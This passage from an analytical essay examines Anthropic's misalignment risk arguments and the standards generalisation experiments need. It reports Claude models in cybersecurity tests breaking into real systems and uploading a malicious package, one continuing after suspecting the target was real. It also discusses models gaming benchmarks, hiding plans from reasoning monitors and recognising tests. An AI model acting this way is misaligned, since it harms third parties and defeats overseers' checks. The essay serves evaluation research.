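The last argument is the most direct and the most threatened by evaluation awareness. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has simply taught its models to game alignment benchmarks. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* points out another problem that the report discloses. Grading during training often put pressure on the models' written reasoning, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable. Evaluators who search that reasoning for hidden plans would then be less likely to find any.

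The report calls each of the four conclusions "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and combines them into "very unlikely". This is reasonable if the arguments would fail for different reasons, but some depend on the same assumption. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a misaligned model can hide from every check, and that each check otherwise misses 10% of misaligned models. A single check then misses 14.5% of misaligned models. If two checks were independent, both would miss the same model 2.1% of the time. Because neither can catch a model that hides from every check, the figure is about 6%, and adding more checks cannot bring it below 5%.

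The arguments for Claim 4, which covers context-dependent misalignment, are similar but made with less confidence. A further argument is that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe by any of the eight routes, and that current models aren't capable enough. This argument is again about capability, and it has the advantage of not requiring anyone to know which inputs would trigger the misalignment.

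Anthropic lists four limitations. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, which would undermine Claim 1 and most of what follows from that claim. Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger. Evaluation awareness might be more common than Anthropic believes, and some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

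The company also raised its overall estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low", although it still considers the evidence compatible with "very low". Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, began a similar argument with prior expectations and the alignment assessment, and only then argued that the model couldn't undermine that assessment. In August, the corresponding claim about covert capabilities came first.

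### How much weight the argument can bear

If models may recognise tests, the limits on what they can do are better evidence for Anthropic's conclusion than the results of its alignment tests. A model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe from that failure under every shift, including the shift from tests to real use, whereas good behaviour in tests doesn't guarantee this. But evaluators have to renew an argument from limited capability for each new model, because evidence that a July model was too weak to do serious harm doesn't apply to a successor that is strong enough. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 after the date the report covers.

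How much the report should reassure anyone also depends on whether its methods would have detected a higher risk. Suppose the risk had a 20% chance of being high before the report, and the methods give a "low" result 95% of the time when the risk is low. If they also give a "low" result 10% of the time when the risk is high, that result reduces the chance of high risk to 2.6%. If they give it 60% of the time when the risk is high, the chance falls only to 13.6%.

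Outside reviewers can check such an argument only as far as their access allows. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's argument on 20 October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. For its March review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) received the unredacted report and other material. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review but made no redactions.

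The main proposal in Cotra's essay is that investigators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that readers don't have to trust the investigators' judgement. Cotra also thinks companies' current safety claims are too general to verify or disprove, and that producing better evidence should come before checking such claims.

### When the model thinks a real system is a test

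Evaluators usually worry that a model will behave better because it recognises a test. A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test:

| | The model believes it is in a test | The model believes the situation is real |
|---|---|---|
| It is in a test | It may hide faults that would appear in use | Its behaviour is better evidence about use |
| The situation is real | It may harm people while believing that nobody is at risk | It behaves as it ordinarily would in use |

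Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cybersecurity evaluations in which this happened. The instructions told the Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the open internet. The models then gained unauthorised access to real systems.

In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public collection of Python software, as Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Fifteen systems downloaded it, according to Open Magazine's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET*. The other incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and an internal research model. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that in the first three incidents to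 become public, the models exploited ordinary weaknesses such as poor passwords. Two of the three affected organisations hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm.

According to Xinhua, Anthropic's explanation is that the models mistook the outside systems for part of the evaluation. If they fully believed this, their attacks are weak evidence of misalignment, because their task was to attack simulated targets. But this belief doesn't seem to explain everything, because Open Magazine reports that one of the older models continued its attack after it began to suspect that the target was real.

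Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the faulty set-up but also identifies two alignment problems behind these incidents and the one at AISI. The first is motivated reasoning, which means reasoning towards a convenient conclusion, and the second is a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. A model pursuing its task has a reason to keep believing it is in a simulation, because that belief makes the attack acceptable. Its stated belief is then partly a result of these alignment problems and not an independent excuse for them.

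Hubinger's cautious model, which assumes by default that it is in a test, would behave well almost everywhere if tests reward good conduct. The same default is dangerous in a cybersecurity exercise, where success means breaking into something. Evaluators therefore can't learn much about how a model treats real systems from an exercise in which they have told it that nothing is real.

Anthropic's first search for such incidents was also incomplete. After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic examined about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while preparing material for METR, it discovered that it had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million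 transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Because its first stage looked for signs of internet access, it would not have found a model that recognised an ordinary offline test and behaved well for that reason.

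## What an experiment must do to support a claim about generalisation

Verdicts such as Anthropic's rely partly on earlier experiments, in which researchers shifted the data, planted a fault or tried a new training method and reported that the result generalised. Whether such a report is convincing often depends on details like how the researchers chose their settings and what the model had already seen. Most of the standards for these experiments come from cases where a result looked better than it was.

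### How the researchers chose the model

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalisation, in which a model trains on data from several domains, such as different hospitals or styles of picture, and then has to work on a new one. The methods were hard to compare because each paper used its own datasets, networks and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a common test, DomainBed, and compared eight specialised methods with ordinary training on seven image datasets. They hid one domain at a time, trained on the others and tried 20 random settings for each method. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

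Someone has to choose one of the 20 resulting models, and they compared three rules for doing so:

- Choose the model that is most accurate on held-out data from the training domains. This assumes that the new domain resembles them.
- Leave out each training domain in turn, train on the rest, and choose the settings with the best average accuracy on the domains left out. This assumes that the new domain comes from the same wider collection.
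- Choose the model that is most accurate on a sample from the test domain.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider choosing a model by its accuracy on the test domain a valid way to benchmark a method. For example, suppose a training method sometimes produces Model A and sometimes Model B. With the two Coloured MNIST training environments as domains, both selection rules that don't use the test domain give Model B. Choosing on the reversed images gives Model A, and a paper using the method can report 75% accuracy under the shift instead of 10%. But that choice requires labelled images from the shift, which a developer preparing for a shift that hasn't happened yet doesn't have.

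The table shows average accuracy in DomainBed. Each Coloured MNIST figure is an average over three experiments, with a different one of the three environments held out each time.

| How the model was chosen | Ordinary training, all datasets | Best specialised method, all datasets | Ordinary training, Coloured MNIST | Invariant risk minimisation, Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
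| Leaving out each training domain | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Sample from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

On Coloured MNIST, invariant risk minimisation beats ordinary training by almost 12 points if researchers select models on the test domain, but has no advantage if they select them on held-out data from the training domains. Selecting the two methods' models by different rules can also create a spurious gain. Over all datasets, invariant risk minimisation averages 69.2% with models selected on the test domain. This is 2.2 points higher than ordinary training with models selected on the training domains, but the difference is 0.3 points when both methods use the same selection rule.

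Using the same test examples to choose a model and report its accuracy also inflates the result. Suppose 20 models are all 75% accurate, and a researcher measures each on the same 200 images and reports the best score. By luck alone, that score will be about 81% on average. DomainBed avoided this error by choosing models on one part of the test domain and reporting their accuracy on another, but the chosen models still had the advantage of being selected with data from the test domain.

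### Whether ordinary training is still hard to beat

Under all three rules, no specialised method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. On four of the datasets, ordinary training also beat the best published results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cite, by between 0.8 and 2.0 points. They credit a larger network, more varied versions of the training images, careful tuning and, on one dataset, more data. They say that some of the specialised methods might improve with the same changes, so their result does not refute the earlier papers. It does show that a new method needs to be compared with ordinary training that has been tuned equally carefully.

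The finding now needs some qualification. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes later benchmark comparisons as mixed, with ordinary training sometimes matching or beating the specialised methods. In its own experiments, which used small datasets with very strong shortcuts, specialised methods often helped a lot. On one artificial dataset, ordinary training averaged 51.1% across the groups, and counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) raised this to 94.5%.

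These methods had information that ordinary training lacked. Four of the five used labels showing which images contained the shortcut. CFKD used a "teacher" that could recognise when a changed image still belonged to its original class. In the experiments, the teacher was a model trained on data without the shortcut, standing in for a human expert. The results therefore suggest that a method can beat ordinary training if someone can supply information about the shortcut, which is a weaker claim than that it can beat ordinary training on the same data.

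The comparison also has two weaknesses. Bender helped to develop CFKD, so the test of that method was not fully independent. To treat all methods alike, the researchers gave one competing method images the model had been trained on, although that method's developers recommend held-out images. The researchers concede that this probably made it less effective.

### Test data that the model already knows

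A test domain can be absent from the training data and still be familiar from pretraining. Most models on these benchmarks are first trained to classify labelled ImageNet photographs. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the accuracy on a new domain came from this pretraining. They compared retraining only the last layer, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged, with retraining the whole network, which makes more use of the training domains.

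| Test domain | Pretraining on ImageNet | Last layer retrained | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (PACS) | With labels | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| Photographs (PACS) | With labels | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| Photographs (Office-Home) | With labels | 79.7% | 75.7% |
| Photographs (Office-Home) | Without labels | 56.7% | 68.6% |

Learning more from the training domains helped greatly on sketches, which look little like ImageNet, but made no difference or did harm on photographs. Most of the accuracy on photographs therefore probably came from pretraining. A method that only preserved the pretrained features could score well on such a test without learning anything general from the training domains.

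The evidence is indirect. Retraining a whole network can damage useful features, and the results do not show that ImageNet contains the test photographs themselves. Yu, Zhang and colleagues recommend pretraining without labels or not pretraining at all. Pretraining without labels reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the network has still seen similar images.

This advice is hard to follow for language models, because their pretraining covers much of the public web. Feng and colleagues could keep certain failures out of their guards' safety training, but not out of the underlying models' pretraining. Researchers can write new test cases after the model's training ends. They can also compare the model before and after applying the new method. Both versions share their pretraining, so familiarity with the test is a less likely explanation for a difference between their scores,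 although it can still inflate both.

### Shifts that separate the possible rules

A shift that looks large can be an undemanding test. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) studied reward models, which pick which of two answers better follows an instruction. A developer might train one on instructions whose answers people can check and hope it is also accurate where they can't. Nobody can measure that accuracy directly, so the researchers built 69 other shifts as analogies, such as training on easy puzzles and testing on hard ones.

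A 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA learned to judge answers to Python programming problems, and then judged answers about American history with 84% accuracy. That accuracy is not enough to show that the model had learned what it means to follow an instruction, because similarly trained models often preferred the disobedient answer when an instruction mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying it. They also preferred accurate answers when the instruction explicitly asked for inaccurate ones.

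The rules "prefer the answer that follows the instruction" and "prefer the answer that looks like ordinary internet text" usually give the same answer, even across subjects as different as programming and history, but they give different answers on the test with the $100. Across all the shifts, the LLaMA model chose the right answer 66% of the time and the answer with lower perplexity 70% of the time. Larger models did better on the shifts that only looked extreme, but on average did no better on those designed to expose a wrong rule.

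An experiment needs at least one shift on which the intended rule and a plausible rival give different answers. Benchmarks that are misspecified, as Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues define the term, lack such a shift. The experiment also needs several kinds of shift, because a method can succeed on one kind and fail on another, as the accuracy estimators in ODP-Bench did.

Testing the same model on several domains also reduces how much researchers can gain by choosing models on test data. Yu, Zhang and colleagues found that this gain shrank by 35% to 79% when a single choice had to serve three test domains instead of one. Settings that happen to suit one domain are less likely to suit three.

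### Telling "cannot" from "does not"

A model may fail on new data because it lacks the necessary ability, or because it has the ability but follows another rule. The small Qwen models that calculated the right number and then chose option A are an example of the second case. An experiment must rule out a lack of ability before it can show that a model failed because it followed the wrong rule.

Clymer and colleagues separate them with a measure called elicitation:

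elicitation = accuracy on the new task ÷ accuracy on the new task after training on it.

The denominator is meant to show what the model is capable of. Suppose two models both score 60% on a new task. After a little training on that task, one reaches 62% and the other 95%. Elicitation is 97% for the first and 63% for the second. The first model was already doing nearly as well as it could, while the second probably had an ability it didn't use.

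With two possible answers, random guessing gives an elicitation above 50%, so Clymer and colleagues also subtract a baseline, the accuracy of always choosing the answer with lower perplexity. On their 15 hardest shifts, the best training method they tested beat this baseline by 12% of the model's capability, compared with about 48% if the model had used its full capability. A standard fine-tuning method beat the baseline by only 4%, despite having the highest accuracy, 94%, when training and test data came from the same distribution.

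Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can go wrong in two ways. Training on the new task may teach the model a new ability. They limited this risk by using at most 650 examples. The new data may also contain its own shortcut. For example, if an evaluator trains Model B on images with reversed colours, the model can score 90% by learning to give the opposite answer for each colour. Its elicitation is then 10% ÷ 90%, or 11%, and the evaluator could wrongly conclude that Model B was able to recognise shapes all along, when it has only learned another rule about colour. Evaluators can avoid this error by measuring capability on data without the shortcut. If the colours are random, a model that has kept no information about shape stays at 50% unless the extra training teaches it to recognise shapes.

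A test proposed by Paul Christiano raises the same difficulty. It involves training a model to answer questions honestly where people can check the answers, then testing whether it stays honest where they can't. The rules "say what you believe" and "say what the person checking would accept" both fit the training data, and differ only where the model knows something the checker doesn't. A useful test question therefore has an answer that the experimenters know but that the people who judged the training answers would get wrong. The model must know the answer too, because otherwise a false reply may be an honest mistake. This condition is the hardest to establish, and a measure like elicitation gives only partial evidence for it.

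### Groups too small to guide a choice

Delzer and Bender's experiments show that an overall score can be misleading. In one, a model learned to recognise breast cancer in tissue from two hospitals. In the training and validation data, 98% of the healthy samples came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous samples from the other. The model classified 99.0% of the validation images correctly. On a test set with equal numbers of images from each combination of hospital and diagnosis, its accuracy was 55.3% overall and 9.2% on the worst combination.

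Reporting the average accuracy across groups is better than reporting overall accuracy, but it can still hide a drop in accuracy on some groups. On photographs of smiling and unsmiling faces, one method raised the group average from 51.3% to 56.3% while accuracy on the worst group fell from 7.3% to 4.8%. A reader needs both the group average and the worst-group accuracy, and preferably the accuracy for every group.

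The researchers chose among corrected models mainly by their average accuracy over the validation groups. In most datasets, the smallest validation groups had only two images each, so a model could only score 0%, 50% or 100% on them. A poor model that is right 30% of the time has a 9% chance of getting both images right. If a researcher tries 20 such models and their errors are independent, there is an 85% chance that at least one gets both right. A good model that is right 90% of the time has a 19% chance of getting at least one wrong.

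Choosing a setting by validation accuracy did not always give the best test accuracy. One method removes the shortcut from a network's internal activity at a chosen layer. On photographs of blond men and women, validation accuracy was highest when the researchers applied the method at layer 1, but test accuracy was highest at layer 6. In other cases, a method did better with inaccurate group labels than with correct ones, which the researchers attribute largely to unreliable model selection. Validation scores were a much better guide on simple artificial images, where two examples represent a group fairly well.

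An evaluator needs roughly 100 examples from a group to know its accuracy to within about ten percentage points, and about 400 for five points. Someone also has to know which groups exist. Delzer and Bender tried to find them automatically with a tool that sorts images by which parts the model relied on. It worked well only on the artificial images, and it often sorted the photographs of faces by background colour instead of gender. A worst-group figure therefore covers only the groups that somebody thought of, and the model may do worse on a group that nobody identified.

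### Separating a shift from random noise

A result can change between two conditions even when the difference between them should not matter. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with detectors that judge whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Across 14,996 pieces of reasoning from eight model families, the detectors' verdicts often changed after edits that should not have affected them, such as rephrasing or translating the text.

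The verdicts also changed when the researchers altered only the random seed, so rephrasing did not cause all of the instability. Suppose a detector changes its verdict on 30% of texts after rephrasing and on 25% when rerun with a new seed. Rephrasing then accounts for only about five points. In the experiment, random variation accounted for more than 80% of the instability. Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that rephrasing alone would change more than 25% of verdicts. It changed 5.0% and 7.4% for the two detectors whose figures they give, and they reported that the prediction had failed.

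This also changed the conclusion about their own method, SIFT, which they had trained to ignore such changes. SIFT reduced unstable verdicts by 64% compared with the best existing detector. But averaging several runs of an ordinary detector gave almost the same overall score, 0.71 against 0.72 for SIFT. Without that comparison, the improvement would have looked like evidence of better generalisation.

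Shifts can still do harm. When the researchers moved existing detectors to new subjects, models or languages, every detector became clearly worse at telling faithful from unfaithful reasoning. Each one's AUC-ROC, on which guessing scores 0.5, fell by at least 0.15. Frequent changes of verdict and loss of accuracy are different problems, so an experiment has to measure both.

Repeating an experiment with new seeds should vary every random choice that could affect the result. DomainBed did this by repeating the hyperparameter search as well as the training. Delzer and Bender trained only one starting model for each version of a dataset, so some of the differences they found between methods may be due to chance. More seeds give a more precise measurement on the shifts tested, but finding out whether the result holds on other shifts requires testing more of them.

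### A recent design with a final unseen test

These precautions matter even more when a program tries hundreds of training methods and keeps the best. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 search for ways to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents trained open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, they received scores on three to five sets of test questions but never saw the questions.

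For each failure, the researchers also held out a benchmark that the agents' instructions never mentioned. It had to test the same mechanism on a different distribution, such as a new scenario, subject or format. Lying under pressure and lying on instruction, for example, are different mechanisms, so a method that prevents the first but not the second has not failed to generalise. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the held-out benchmark used agents with tools.

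The highest-scoring method for each failure beat the untrained model on all ten held-out benchmarks. The researchers then used the same benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, so these no longer provided an unseen test. For the final test they used Petri, the auditing agent, which generated new conversations of up to five turns, and they did not use its results to choose any method. The chosen methods made the models safer on almost every combination of failure and conversation length, and the gains also appeared on models up to 4.7 times as large.

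The share of the improvement that survived varied widely. On the questions used in the search, the best method for deception closed 82% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. In the audit, which scores behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10, it lowered the deception score from 7.5 to about 5.7, or 28% of the possible improvement. For prompt injection, the audit score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86%. A method from the middle of the deception ranking did as well in the audit as the best one, so the best method's extra gains in the search may have been specific to the benchmarks. The researchers tested only four methods for each of the two failures, which they say is too few to be sure.

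Searching for methods on several benchmarks turned out to be essential. When agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, they closed 70.9% of the gap on it, but the same method closed only 2.0% on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). With jailbreaks, three teams each optimised one benchmark, and their methods had almost no effect on the others on average. Many of these methods also raised the score by teaching the model to refuse harmless requests, and a separate check was needed to catch this.

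The study is less conclusive about side effects. The researchers rejected a method if it clearly reduced general ability, but their tests were so small that a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points could pass. Finding no significant decline in such a test is therefore weak evidence that there was none. Accuracy at following detailed instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

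The audit also does not represent real use. A Claude model both ran and judged the conversations, and the researchers did not test whether the gains would last through extensive further training. In a later experiment, agents improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using Petri's scores to guide the search. The resulting model scored 65%, close to the released model's 72%. Because the search targeted Petri's scores, the 65% measures how well the search succeeded. A claim about generalisation would need another test that the search had not used.

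### A checklist for each kind of claim

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| An accuracy estimate | Comparisons with true labels on several past shifts, including one that makes a shortcut misleading. Errors in percentage points as well as rankings. A few labels from the new distribution, if anyone can get them. |
| A certificate | A shift set that a reader can understand and dispute. Past shifts on which someone has checked the assumption. How often the procedure issues a certificate on real data, and how often those certificates are wrong. |
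| A detector | The share of failures it catches among kinds absent from its training. False alarms on harmless but unfamiliar inputs. Repeated runs, and a comparison with simple alternatives such as averaging several runs or asking for help at random. |
| An audit that found no fault | The auditor's success rate on hidden faults like the suspected one, and its false alarms on sound models. Evidence that the model did not behave well because it recognised the test. |
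| A better training method | Ordinary training with equal tuning and the same rule for choosing models. Several shifts and seeds, with results for the worst group. Test data absent from pretraining as far as possible, a check for side effects, and a final shift that played no part in development. |
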